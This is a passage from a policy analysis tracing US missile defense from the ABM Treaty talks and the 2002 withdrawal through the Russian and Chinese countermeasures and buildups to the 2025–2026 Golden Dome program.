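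Wolfowitz's argument is the better one because it doesn't depend on the enemy being irrational. But it is hard to limit to rogue states. China then had about twenty missiles that could reach the United States, and a Chinese general had asked whether Americans would trade Los Angeles for Taipei. A shield that freed the United States to defend South Korea might also free it to defend Taiwan.

### Clinton's draft protocol

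The Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense* describes the Clinton administration's plan for 100 interceptors in Alaska, enough to defend against an attack of perhaps 20 missiles. The system might later grow to 200 or 250 interceptors at more than one site. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Alaskan site would cost $23 billion to $25 billion through 2015.

The ABM Treaty allowed 100 interceptors, but not to defend the whole country. In January 2000 American negotiators gave Russia a draft protocol that would make an exception to that restriction. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* later published the draft and its talking points, translated from a Russian copy. The American government neither confirmed nor denied that they were authentic.

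The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Draft Protocol to the ABM Treaty and Associated 'Talking Points'* reproduces much of the material. The protocol would have let each side inspect the other's interceptors, which the Soviet Union would never have accepted in 1972. It would also have loosened the treaty's limits on radars by letting each side use its existing early-warning radars to support the defense and build one more radar anywhere on its territory.

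The talking points' answer to the first-strike argument is that Russia could still deliver at least a few hundred warheads after a surprise American attack, and the planned system could stop only several dozen. If Russia launched on warning, it could send about a thousand warheads and two or three times as many decoys.

The numbers support the American case, but part of the reassurance oddly relied on Russia keeping its missiles on constant alert, even though the shield was partly meant to stop accidental launches.

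Russian officials were more worried about what would come after the first hundred interceptors. The draft let either side call for new negotiations, as early as March 2001, on "more effective" defenses, and the United States said it expected to need them. Defense Minister Igor Sergeyev argued that the strength of a defense depends mainly on the sensors that find, track and identify warheads. Russian analysts thought the United States could add interceptors quickly once those sensors were in place. In its talking points, the United States claimed that interceptors were the slow part and that Russia would have years of notice.

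Russia's arsenal was also shrinking for lack of money, perhaps to fewer than 1,500 warheads. Russian analysts imagined an American first strike with nuclear and precise conventional weapons, after which a few hundred interceptors might stop the warheads Russia had left. The system in the draft protocol could not have done this, but a larger successor might have, if Russia's forces had continued to decline and become easier to destroy.

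Sergeyev went further, arguing that the real target had to be Russia because poor countries could hardly afford ICBMs and retaliation would deter them anyway. This doesn't follow, because governments often sincerely exaggerate threats. In 1998, even members of the commission who disagreed about missile defense had agreed about the danger.

Clinton also lacked support at home. Boese (2000), in *Leaked Documents Detail U.S. ABM Strategy*, reports that senior Republican senators thought the planned defense was too small and warned Clinton that the Senate would probably not approve the kind of agreement he was proposing. Russia would therefore have been making a concession in return for limits that the Senate might reject.

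On September 1, 2000, Clinton left the decision to his successor. Two of the three interception tests had failed, and several close allies disliked the plan.

### Bush's decision to withdraw

George W. Bush wanted a bigger system, with interceptors on land, at sea and perhaps in space. His main complaint about the treaty was its restrictions on testing. In October 2001 Rumsfeld, now defense secretary again, postponed three tests that would have broken those restrictions. In one, a Navy ship's radar would have tracked an interceptor.

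Bush and President Vladimir Putin met in Washington and Texas that November amid rumors of a deal. Talks broke down because Russia wanted to review the American test program item by item, which the administration thought would amount to a Russian veto. Putin said afterwards that he had been ready to modify the treaty, but that the Americans would discuss only a joint withdrawal. According to Boese's *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*, Rumsfeld acknowledged that the administration had spent most of the year on that idea.

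It is unclear how much Putin would have conceded. His defense minister, Sergei Ivanov, had said in September that any changes to the treaty must not weaken its ban on a nationwide defense, which Bush meant to build.

The September 11 attacks made withdrawal easier. Democrats in Congress wanted to show unity, so they dropped a provision that would have required congressional approval for tests that violated the treaty. The hijackers had used airliners, which no missile defense would have stopped, but Kile notes that supporters and critics of the program both claimed the attacks proved them right.

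Bush announced the withdrawal on December 13, 2001. The formal notice, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, had to identify the "extraordinary events" behind the decision. In it, the administration noted that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that relations with Russia were now cooperative. It argued that states and other groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction, that some had recently shown they were willing to use them against the United States, and that several states were developing long-range missiles.

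The withdrawal notice combined two different dangers. Terrorists had shown that they would kill thousands of Americans, but they had no long-range missiles. North Korea was working on such missiles but had not shown that it would use them and accept being destroyed in return. Senator Joseph Biden doubted that any of this met the treaty's standard for withdrawal, but he admitted that winning the legal argument would not stop the president.

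Biden and Senator Carl Levin said the treaty was not yet blocking any test the program needed. They predicted that missile defense could set off new arms races, especially in Asia, and draw attention away from more likely threats. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ranked a long-range missile attack as the least likely threat. Ivanov asked why other countries should respect their agreements if the United States did not. Secretary of State Colin Powell dismissed the fear of arms races with Russia or China, saying the defenses were not directed at them.

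Putin responded calmly in a statement that Lavrov (2001) passed on to the United Nations in *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative*. Putin called the decision to withdraw "mistaken" but said it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia had long had an effective system for getting through missile defenses. He asked for a legally binding agreement to cut each side to between 1,500 and 2,200 warheads. The White House welcomed his assurance that the decision posed no threat.

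Putin had reason to believe what he said, because Soviet engineers had been planning countermeasures since the 1980s. He also had reason to say it even if he didn't believe it, because he wanted economic growth, better relations with the West and a treaty to reduce American forces while his own were shrinking for lack of money. Ivanov called the American shield a "myth" and an arms race over it "senseless". Many Russian officers and politicians were angrier. One defense analyst said that Russians had lost their last chance to pretend they were equal to the United States.

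The withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002. The next day, Russia abandoned START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never entered into force.

### Forty-four interceptors

In 2001 the Pentagon asked for a "test bed" that included five interceptor silos at Fort Greely, Alaska, and officials said it could also be used in an emergency. Critics called it an early deployment in disguise, and they were largely right. Bush ordered a deployment in December 2002, and crews lowered the first interceptor into its silo at Fort Greely in July 2004.

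This became the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system. Bush planned 44 interceptors, Barack Obama's administration capped the number at 30, and Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel returned to 44 in 2013, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) still lists 44. Forty are in Alaska and four are at Vandenberg in California.

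Clinton's proposed protocol would have limited the United States to 100 interceptors against ICBMs. In nearly a quarter of a century without a treaty, the country has installed fewer than half that many. Adding interceptors turned out to be slow, so on this point the American talking points of 2000 were more accurate than Sergeyev's warnings. But the California site, the floating radar in the Pacific and the ships that have tracked long-range missiles would all have violated the old treaty.

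GAO reported in 2024 that the interceptors were approaching the end of their planned twenty-year lives. Novelly (2026) reports in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* that their replacement had recently passed two tests, after motor problems had delayed it by 18 months.

The Navy's Aegis ships carry a smaller interceptor, the SM-3. It is mainly meant to protect allies and American forces from shorter-range missiles, but in 2020 a newer version destroyed an ICBM-type target in a test. That matters to Russia and China because the United States has dozens of these ships and can move them. The CBO expects the Navy to have 94 Aegis ships by 2029, all of which could be equipped for missile defense. In the 1960s, American analysts faced a similar uncertainty about whether the Soviet "Tallinn" sites could defend against missiles.

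### Romania, Poland and the offers of joint defense

An Iranian missile aimed at the eastern United States would fly over Europe. Bush therefore proposed ten large interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic. Russia objected, and American officials answered that ten interceptors would make no difference against an arsenal of thousands. Russian officials again suspected that the United States would add more later.

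Obama canceled this plan in 2009 and replaced it with SM-3 interceptors, first on ships and then at two land sites. The site at Deveselu, Romania, became operational in 2016, and NATO declared the one at Redzikowo, Poland, ready in 2024. Their stated purpose is to protect Europe from Iran.

Russia had two main objections to the new plan. The first was that later versions of the SM-3 might be able to intercept Russian ICBMs. The current interceptors are poorly placed to do so, because missiles from Russia to the United States fly north over the Arctic and the interceptors would have to chase them. Obama's plan originally included a faster version meant to intercept ICBMs, which would have been a greater concern. His administration canceled that version in 2013, but Russia continued to object.

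The second objection was about the launchers at both sites, which are based on a naval model that also fires Tomahawk cruise missiles. Those missiles could hit targets in Russia. The United States said the land version lacked the equipment to fire them, but satellite pictures could not confirm this. In early 2022 it offered to discuss a way for Russia to check that there were no Tomahawks at the sites, but Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later.

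The two sides tried several times to turn the dispute into a joint project. In June 2000 Putin proposed that Russia and European countries build a defense together against shorter-range missiles, and in February 2001 his government gave NATO a nine-page paper on the idea, with no costs or schedule. Clinton's defense secretary said the proposed defense could supplement the American system but not replace it, because it would not protect the United States from long-range missiles. Many Europeans suspected Russia of trying to divide them from the Americans.

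Putin tried again in 2007, offering the use of a Russian-operated radar in Azerbaijan, close to Iran, if Bush gave up the sites in Poland and the Czech Republic. Bush was interested in the radar but wanted to keep the sites. In 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev suggested that Russia and NATO each take a sector and shoot down missiles crossing it. NATO preferred two separate systems that shared warning data, because its members did not want to depend on Russia to protect them. Russia then asked for a legally binding promise that the system would never be directed against it. The Obama administration would give only political assurances, and a treaty limiting missile defense would have had little chance in the Senate. NATO suspended practical cooperation in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea.

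Joint defense was meant to create trust, but each version required a good deal of trust from the start. Russia also wanted some control over what the United States built, which every American administration refused.

### Did the United States aim its shield at Russia and China?

Three administrations published reviews of missile defense policy between 2010 and 2022, and all three described the homeland system's purpose in nearly the same way. Obama's 2010 review said that the system was meant to defend against countries such as North Korea and Iran. It could not cope with a large Russian or Chinese attack, and the administration did not intend it to affect the strategic balance with either country.

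Donald Trump's 2019 review was more ambitious in tone. At its launch, Trump said the goal was to destroy any missile fired at the United States from anywhere, but the document still left Russian and Chinese ICBMs to nuclear deterrence. It also raised the possibility of a larger system, with options that included, according to CBO's *Costs of Implementing Recommendations of the 2019 Missile Defense Review*, going from 60 planned interceptors at Fort Greely to 100, adding a third site, and studying interceptors in space. Joe Biden's 2022 review kept the existing policy and said that the ground-based system was neither intended for Russian and Chinese missile forces nor able to defeat them.

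In all three reviews, the United States also reserved the right to use the interceptors against a missile from any country. This is sensible, since no president would refuse on principle to intercept a single Chinese missile, but it meant that the system was limited by its size rather than by a rule about which countries' missiles it could intercept.

Congress was less consistent. In 2016 it removed the word "limited" from the 1999 policy. But its defense act for 2020 set an official policy of relying on nuclear deterrence against the intercontinental missiles of "near-peer" countries and improving defenses against rogue states, as the Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* notes.

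Russia and China had little reason to treat these statements as permanent, because a president could change the policy without asking the Senate or giving six months' notice. Trump did so in January 2025, when he ordered a shield against missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries".

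## How did Russia and China respond after 2002, and how much of it was due to missile defense?

When the United States left the ABM Treaty, Senators Joseph Biden and Carl Levin warned of new arms races, especially in Asia. Russia has since developed several weapons that could get around American missile defenses, and China has roughly tripled its stockpile of nuclear warheads. But Russia's arsenal kept shrinking for years after the withdrawal, and China's rapid expansion began only around 2020. Missile defense seems to have strongly influenced the kinds of weapons Russia built. Any effect on the number of Russian weapons is much harder to find, and missile defense is probably one of several causes of China's expansion.

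### From START II to the end of New START

START II, which Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed in January 1993, would have banned ICBMs with multiple warheads (MIRVs), which increase the incentive to strike first. The US Senate approved the treaty in 1996 by 87 votes to 4. The Russian parliament didn't approve it until April 2000, and only on the condition that the United States keep the ABM Treaty and the Senate ratify a 1997 agreement on which regional defenses that treaty allowed. Republican senators led by Jesse Helms opposed any limits on missile defense, and the Senate never ratified the agreement.

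Russia's decision to abandon START II in June 2002 was the most direct response to the American withdrawal, since its parliament had made START II conditional on the United States staying in the ABM Treaty two years earlier. Russia now has about 324 nuclear-armed ICBMs, which Kristensen and colleagues estimate could carry 1,092 warheads. START II would have limited the same missiles to one warhead each, or 324 in total.

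Still, START II was already stuck over the 1997 agreement, and Russia disliked it partly because it could not afford to replace its Soviet missiles one for one, and MIRVs let it keep more warheads on fewer missiles. The Russian government might have dropped or renegotiated START II anyway, and the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty gave it a good excuse.

The United States and Russia also kept cutting their nuclear arsenals. In May 2002, three weeks before the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by 2012. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025), Russian negotiators secured a reference in New START's preamble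 to the "interrelationship" between strategic offense and defense. But when the Senate approved the treaty, it declared that New START did not restrict American missile defenses.

Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. In its last report under the treaty, in September 2022, Russia had listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's main limits for a year after it expired. The treaty expired in early February 2026. The United States rejected the offer, and Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, called New START a "bad deal".

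Russia then said that it would keep to the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*. If Russia abandoned the limits, it could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 percent by loading more onto its existing missiles and bombers, Kristensen and colleagues calculate. Arming the bombers would take hours or days and the submarines months, but changing the warheads on every ICBM could take several years.

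### The weapons Putin presented in March 2018

In his annual address in March 2018, Putin presented six new weapons that he said the United States could not intercept. He described them as restoring Russia's deterrent after the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty (Cole 2026, *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?*). Two of them, the Kinzhal and Zircon missiles, have shorter ranges. Russia has fired both at Ukraine with conventional warheads, and Ukraine says it has shot down Kinzhals. The other four can reach the United States or are intended to.

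Avangard is a glide vehicle. A rocket accelerates it, and it then glides through the upper atmosphere to its target. Russia says it can travel at more than 20 times the speed of sound, but an ordinary ICBM warhead is about as fast. Its advantage is that it can maneuver and spends most of its journey too low for the American interceptors in Alaska and California, which hit warheads in space.

Sarmat is a very large ICBM that will probably carry up to ten warheads along with decoys, so it can overload a defense in the traditional way. It could also approach the United States over the South Pole. Infrared satellites would still detect the launch, so 9DASHLINE's *The RS-28 Sarmat* overstates the surprise when it argues that America's early-warning radars all face north and would miss the missile. But interceptors also need radars to track the warheads, and a southern approach would make that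 harder. The polar route may matter less in practice than in speeches, and Kristensen and colleagues suspect that the missile's extreme range is mainly for publicity.

Burevestnik is a cruise missile that reportedly runs on a small nuclear reactor, which would let it fly for thousands of miles at low altitude and go around radars. Interceptors built to hit warheads in space can't stop it, though fighters and ordinary air defenses could presumably shoot it down if they found it. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo that would cross an ocean underwater, out of reach of any missile defense.

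| | How it would avoid a shield | Tests | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avangard | Glides below the interceptors and maneuvers | Putin watched one in December 2018 | About a dozen on old SS-19 missiles |
| Sarmat | Carries many warheads and decoys, and can approach from the south | Two successes and at least three failures | First missile possibly in its silo |
| Burevestnik | Flies low and goes around radars | Many failures, then an apparent success in October 2025 | Launch site under construction in March |
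| Poseidon | Travels underwater | Tested in October 2025 | Probably not operational, with delivery planned for 2027 |

Avangard is the only one of the four that Russia has clearly deployed. One regiment finished receiving it in 2021. Russia reported that a second regiment had finished receiving it in 2023, but satellite images still showed construction at its site in March 2026.

Russia originally planned to introduce the Sarmat missile in 2018. Its flight on May 12, 2026, was only the second confirmed success, after one in April 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile*. One of the failures in between badly damaged the test silo. The first missile may now be in service. *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service* (Shoaib, 2026) describes a June 6 satellite picture of a silo at Uzhur in Siberia, which shows an empty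 loading vehicle with its platform raised and a crane of the kind Russian crews use to install warheads. Analysts at the International Institute for Strategic Studies think the crew had probably just loaded a Sarmat, although the missile is not visible. If they are right, Russia loaded the missile less than four weeks after the May flight.

Burevestnik has the worst test record. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research group, counted at least 13 tests since 2016 with only two partial successes. In 2019 an explosion during an attempt to recover a missile lost at sea killed five scientists and two soldiers. A flight in October 2025 seems to have been the first successful long one. Two weeks later Putin announced that Burevestnik and Poseidon were ready for deployment, but there is little outside evidence for this. Only four of nine suspected launcher garages at the likely Burevestnik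 site north of Moscow were complete in March 2026, and the submarine *Khabarovsk*, the second able to carry Poseidon, was not launched until November 2025.

### China's expansion

The Pentagon estimated China's stockpile at slightly over 200 warheads in 2020. Its latest report, summarized by Breaking Defense (2025), puts the number in the low 600s through 2024. The Pentagon says production had slowed but still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. In 2022 it also projected about 1,500 by 2035, but it has since stopped publishing that projection. The United States has around 3,700 warheads.

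Outside estimates are similar. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the stockpile at about 620 warheads, the same figure that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute gives, according to *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026). The two estimates are not fully independent, because Kristensen also works on the Stockholm institute's. He and his colleagues acknowledge that the missiles they can see do not account for the Pentagon's number, which they can match only by assuming that China has made up to 160 warheads for silos that may still be empty.

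In 2021 American researchers, including Jeffrey Lewis, Decker Eveleth, Matt Korda and Kristensen, found three large fields of missile silos in satellite pictures of northern China. Construction had begun in March 2020. The field at Yumen has 120 silos, Hami has 110 and Yulin has 90, all spaced about three kilometers apart. China is also adding 30 silos for its older DF-5 missiles in mountains farther south. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 of the silos in the three fields. Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial satellite pictures and saw no widespread loading, though they may have missed it. American intelligence reported in early 2024 that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not open properly.

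Some Chinese missiles carry MIRVs. The DF-5B can carry up to five warheads and the newer DF-41, which travels by road, probably up to three. The DF-31, the type reported in the new silos, seems to carry only one. If China put a DF-31 in every new silo, its ICBMs would carry about 600 warheads, compared with just over 400 now.

China's six missile submarines carry 12 missiles each. The older JL-2 missile could not hit the continental United States from waters near China, but the Pentagon believes China has replaced it with the longer-range JL-3. China is building more submarines of the same class and a new class.

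In July 2021 China tested a weapon that entered orbit, flew most of the way around the world and released a glider, which came close to its target. The flight covered about 40,000 kilometers in more than 100 minutes. Such a weapon could approach from any direction and turn after leaving orbit, so a defender would have trouble predicting where it was going.

China has also been building an early-warning system, with ground-based radars and probably five satellites by early 2025. The Pentagon thinks China wants to be able to launch its missiles before an incoming attack destroys them. In a 2021 exercise, instructors told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes, and the commander ordered an immediate launch instead of evacuating. Kristensen and colleagues caution that these preparations may only be meant to allow a quick launch in a crisis. China still stores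 nearly all its warheads away from its missiles.

### How Chinese specialists explain the buildup

The Chinese government has barely acknowledged the silo fields and has given no official reason for them. Its policy is to keep nuclear forces at the "minimum level required for national security", but it has never specified that level. It could therefore raise the minimum in response to a rival's missile defenses without announcing any change in policy.

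In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) argues from Chinese sources that China's strategy has not changed, although many officials in Washington think that China has given up this policy and wants to match the American arsenal. Since the 1960s, he argues, the size and shape of the force have depended on whom Chinese leaders saw as their main adversary. They built the force of the 1980s against the Soviet Union, and in his account they now apply the same strategy to a new adversary.

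If Zhang is right, China is reacting to American power as a whole. American interceptors matter to Chinese planners, but so do accurate American missiles, American submarines and a possible war over Taiwan. His explanation also helps explain why China waited so long after 2002 to respond, since its relations with the United States became openly hostile only in the late 2010s.

Other Chinese writers link the buildup more closely to missile defense. CSIS's *Golden Dome for America* reports that before Trump announced his shield, Chinese scholars were arguing that China had to restore mutual assured destruction because American nuclear policy had become more aggressive. They see missile defense as part of an American search for "absolute security", meaning safety for one country without regard for anyone else's. This is close to the first-strike argument that Soviet negotiators made in 1969.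 But scholars who write for journals with ties to the Chinese state also have a reason to present China's weapons as a reaction to another country's.

Kristensen and colleagues cite the work of Tong Zhao, a Chinese specialist on nuclear policy, for the possibility that China sees nuclear weapons as a way to influence the global balance of power as well as to deter attack. A larger arsenal could serve the political purpose even if the United States had no missile defenses.

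### Effects on the kinds of weapons

Putin's statements before any of the new Russian weapons appeared support the case that missile defense shaped them. According to CSIS, he pledged privately in 2000 that Russia would answer an American homeland defense with "asymmetric" countermeasures, and in 2001 he said publicly that Russia could overcome such a defense. He therefore did not invent the connection in 2018 to justify weapons he already had.

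The designs of Russia's new weapons are better evidence of its motives than its statements. Burevestnik and Poseidon are slow, dangerous to test and expensive for the few warheads they would deliver. Without an American missile defense, an ordinary ICBM could destroy the same targets in about half an hour. It is hard to see why a military planner would want either weapon except as insurance against a very good missile defense.

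Russia is also reportedly developing a less famous countermeasure, a version of its Yars missile called the Yars-M, in which each warhead has its own propulsion. The warheads could separate earlier in flight, so a defender would have less time to destroy them all with one hit. Soviet engineers had a similar idea for the SS-18 in the 1980s.

Work on some of the weapons began long before 2002. Avangard descends from a glider that the Soviet Union flew in 1990, when Soviet designers were looking for ways to defeat the Strategic Defense Initiative. The early start is evidence that American missile defense plans were already influencing Soviet weapons, and it suggests that the end of the ABM Treaty mattered less than people on both sides have claimed.

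Sarmat is the weakest example of a response to missile defense. It replaces the SS-18, a Soviet missile designed and built in Ukraine. Ukrainian specialists helped maintain the SS-18s until Russia seized Crimea in 2014, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Launches updates*. Russia had ordered Sarmat in 2011, so the break with Ukraine did not cause the project, but Russia would have needed to replace the aging SS-18s anyway. The SS-18 already carried ten warheads and decoys. Missile defense may explain Sarmat's route over the South Pole, but not why Russia wanted a heavy missile.

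Bureaucratic interests probably also played a part. *Busting the Burevestnik* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2024) discusses how rivalries and interests inside the Russian system might sustain work on such a strange weapon. Burevestnik survived almost ten years of failures and a fatal accident, setbacks that would have ended many programs with only a military purpose. The Soviet defense industry had relabeled old projects as answers to Reagan's shield, and its successors may have done something similar.

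Prestige matters too. Putin showed the weapons in a televised speech with animations, although Russia's existing arsenal could already overwhelm the 44 American interceptors.

These explanations are compatible. A design bureau is most likely to get money by citing a threat its government already believes in, and Kristensen and colleagues write that Russian leaders have long believed American missile defense is a danger. They also list other motives, including the wish for parity with the United States, prestige and the weakness of Russia's conventional forces. Those motives could have led Russia to build more ordinary missiles, so they do not explain why it chose to develop a nuclear-powered torpedo.

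The evidence on China is more mixed. The orbital weapon China tested in 2021 looks most like a response to missile defense, because an ordinary ICBM can reach the United States faster and more simply. China could have wanted MIRVs to overload a defense or to cover more targets, and the timing doesn't show which. China tested warheads small enough for MIRVs in the 1990s and began work on the DF-41 late in that decade, before the United States left the ABM Treaty but while Congress was already debating a national missile defense.

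China's new silos mainly make a first strike more difficult, and they don't help a warhead get past an interceptor. If the United States assigned two warheads to each of the 320 new silos in the northern fields, it would use 640, almost half of the warheads it has on long-range missiles. It would have to target every silo unless it knew which ones were empty.

The fields also lie deep inland, beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, according to Kristensen and colleagues. This suggests that China also fears the United States could destroy its nuclear missiles without using nuclear weapons. Chinese officials have said privately that China might respond to such an attack with nuclear weapons despite its promise never to use them first. Early-warning satellites likewise protect against any first strike, whether or not the attacker has missile defenses.

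However, missile defense makes a first strike more dangerous to China. Kristensen and colleagues judge that no attacker could prevent China from retaliating with at least some of the missiles it hides in mountain tunnels. Those missiles may be enough to deter a country without defenses, but they give China much less assurance against one with interceptors designed to stop a handful of warheads. China might therefore build silos partly because of missile defense, even though silos are not a countermeasure in the usual sense.

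### Effects on the number of weapons

American officials who dismissed the danger of an arms race with Russia in 2001 were right for at least twenty years. Russia was the country most likely to build more weapons in response to the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, but its ICBM force has shrunk for three decades, and it is still replacing old missiles with fewer new ones. Between the Moscow Treaty and 2022, the limit on its deployed strategic warheads fell by 150 to 650, depending on whether one counts from the bottom or the top of the Moscow Treaty's range, and Russia complied. The United States also cut its forces.

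This does not prove that missile defense had no effect. Both countries had far more weapons than they wanted in 2002, and Russia was short of money, so the numbers would have fallen in any case. They might have fallen further if Russia had been less worried about a future shield. Russian negotiators raised missile defense in every major negotiation, and during the Biden administration they still listed it, along with precise conventional weapons, among the things that affected strategic stability. That worry would give Russia a reason to stop cutting at 1,550 warheads, but parity with the United States is an equally good reason, and there is no way to measure how much further Russia would have cut if it had been less worried.

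The abandonment of START II left Russia free to put more warheads on each missile. That mattered little while New START limited the total number of warheads. Now that New START has expired, Russia could add warheads to its ICBMs much faster than it could build new missiles.

Missile defense's effect on China is harder to judge, because China's arsenal has grown. The main problem with attributing that growth to missile defense is that it came so late. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency predicted that China might have more than 460 nuclear weapons by 2020. The United States then left the ABM Treaty and installed its interceptors, but in 2020 China had fewer than half the predicted number of weapons. A shortage of bomb material probably doesn't explain the delay. China seems to have made most of its military plutonium before the early 1990s, and it had enough left to double its stockpile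 when it decided to.

The delay is especially odd because missile defense should have worried China most in the 2000s. China then had only twenty or so missiles that could reach the United States. If an American first strike had destroyed nine-tenths of them, even the first few interceptors in Alaska might have stopped the rest. China responded to this vulnerability in those years mainly by introducing truck-mounted missiles, which were harder to find, and greatly enlarged its force only later.

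The American shield changed little around the time construction started at Yumen in March 2020, and it still had 44 interceptors. The Trump administration's ambitious 2019 review may have alarmed Chinese leaders, but 320 silos take a long time to plan, and they may have decided to build them before the review appeared. The United States did not test a ship-based interceptor against an ICBM-type target until later in 2020.

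Other things had changed more. Relations with the United States were deteriorating quickly. In 2019 the United States left the INF Treaty, which had barred it from deploying land-based medium-range missiles, and it could now place them close enough to strike targets in China. Xi Jinping wanted a world-class military. A conflict over Taiwan seemed more likely, and a larger arsenal might discourage the United States from intervening, or from threatening to use nuclear weapons if it did. The Pentagon has attributed this reasoning to China, much as Paul Wolfowitz attributed it to smaller countries.

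Part of the buildup clearly has nothing to do with missile defense of the American homeland. Since 2018, China has increased its launchers for the DF-26 missile from 18 to roughly 300. The DF-26 has a range of about 4,000 kilometers, so it can hit Guam and all of India but not the United States proper. Most of these missiles probably carry conventional warheads, but Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has assigned them about 100 nuclear warheads, around a sixth of its nuclear stockpile.

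The size of China's expansion doesn't show how much of it was due to missile defense, because almost any increase could be a response to 44 American interceptors under some set of assumptions. If Chinese planners expected to lose nine-tenths of their warheads in a first strike and assumed that every interceptor would destroy one warhead, they would need 440 more warheads for 44 more to survive the strike. China has added about 400 since 2020, so a very cautious planner could justify the whole buildup by missile defense alone. A planner who expected half the warheads to survive, and knew that the United States would fire four or five interceptors at each object, would need about 20 more, and good decoys would be cheaper still.

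Kristensen and colleagues doubt that China built the silos for any single reason. They mention missile defense alongside protection against a first strike, a better balance between silos and mobile launchers, improvements in the American, Russian and Indian arsenals, and prestige. This seems right, but it doesn't settle how much China would have built if the United States had stayed in the ABM Treaty. China would still have had most of the other motives, so some expansion was likely. It might well have been smaller, because Chinese planners could have counted on every surviving missile reaching the United States.

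China had been building its silo fields for almost five years when Trump ordered Golden Dome in January 2025, so Golden Dome did not start the expansion. CSIS expects Chinese leaders to see the order as vindicating their earlier decision.

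## What is Golden Dome meant to do, and how have rivals reacted?

Donald Trump ordered a new missile shield on January 27, 2025, a week after returning to office. It was the most ambitious missile defense effort by an American government since Reagan's. The general who runs the program has since chosen a much smaller first goal, but Russia and China object mainly to the original order.

### The executive order

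In *The Iron Dome for America* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump complained that since 2002 American policy had been "only to stay ahead of rogue-nation threats" and of accidental or unauthorized launches. He replaced this with a policy of defending the country against "any foreign aerial attack on the Homeland" and gave the secretary of defense 60 days to produce a plan.

The plan had to cover ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from "peer" and "near-peer" adversaries as well as rogue states. Only Russia and China fit the first two labels, though Trump did not name them. He asked for "proliferated" (numerous) space-based interceptors that could hit missiles in the boost phase. He also asked for ways to destroy missiles before launch, and for a last layer of interceptors against a "countervalue" attack, one aimed at cities and industry.

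Congress had already loosened the policy of relying only on nuclear deterrence against Russian and Chinese ICBMs. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, told Satellite Today (2025) that the fiscal 2024 defense act had removed limits on aiming missile defenses at near-peer adversaries. Trump's order went further and required a shield against them.

A rival would notice that destroying missiles before launch and intercepting the rest is damage limitation, the strategy that American analysts once feared from the Soviet Union. In the same order, Trump promised to "guarantee" the American second-strike capability, so the United States would keep its own ability to retaliate while trying to take away everyone else's.

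Trump gave more details about the shield, by then called Golden Dome, at the White House on May 20, 2025. He said it would stop missiles launched from the other side of the world or from space, cost $175 billion, and take three years, according to *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique* (Liang, 2025).

### A narrower first stage

The Pentagon said little in public about Golden Dome's design for more than a year. Then, on September 17, 2026, General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who directs the program, told a conference in Ohio that his priority was defense against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack". The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) calls this the first public account of how the Pentagon realistically plans to carry out the order.

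A decapitation attack is a surprise attack on the leaders who could order retaliation. It might take only a few missiles, perhaps from a submarine near the coast. If it worked, hundreds of American warheads could survive with nobody left who had the authority to launch them.

Guetlein described two stages. By 2028 the Pentagon would connect its existing systems into a defense against these smaller attacks. By 2035 it would add new technologies, including better sensors and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. Trump's three-year deadline therefore still stands, but much less is due by then. The technologies Guetlein listed for 2035 do not indicate how large an attack the finished system should stop.

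Protecting leaders from a surprise attack is an old and fairly respectable aim. It mostly helps a country retaliate, so it supports the order's commitment to second-strike capability. Even the ABM Treaty allowed each side to defend its capital.

### Money, contracts and votes

Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system able to carry out the whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years. Guetlein says outside estimators do not understand his design. But David Mosher, the budget office's director for national security analysis, said in August that the Pentagon had refused to brief the office on it.

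Congress provided about $24 billion for Golden Dome in July 2025 through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate majority pass a bill without the other party's votes. In November 2026 Marcia Holmes, the program's deputy director, said that her office had obligated all its funding, meaning committed it under contracts, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Contractors are paid as they do the work, so much of the money has probably not been spent yet. Holmes also said that the command-and-control system had passed several tests "with flying colors", though the Pentagon has released few details.

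The July 2025 funding included $5.6 billion for space-based interceptors, which the Space Force is developing through a prize contest with four milestones. In August Guetlein announced that twelve contractors had passed the first, a set of ground tests. According to an Arms Control Association summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the companies moved data from sensors to interceptors and demonstrated propulsion systems, though not every company had to do both.

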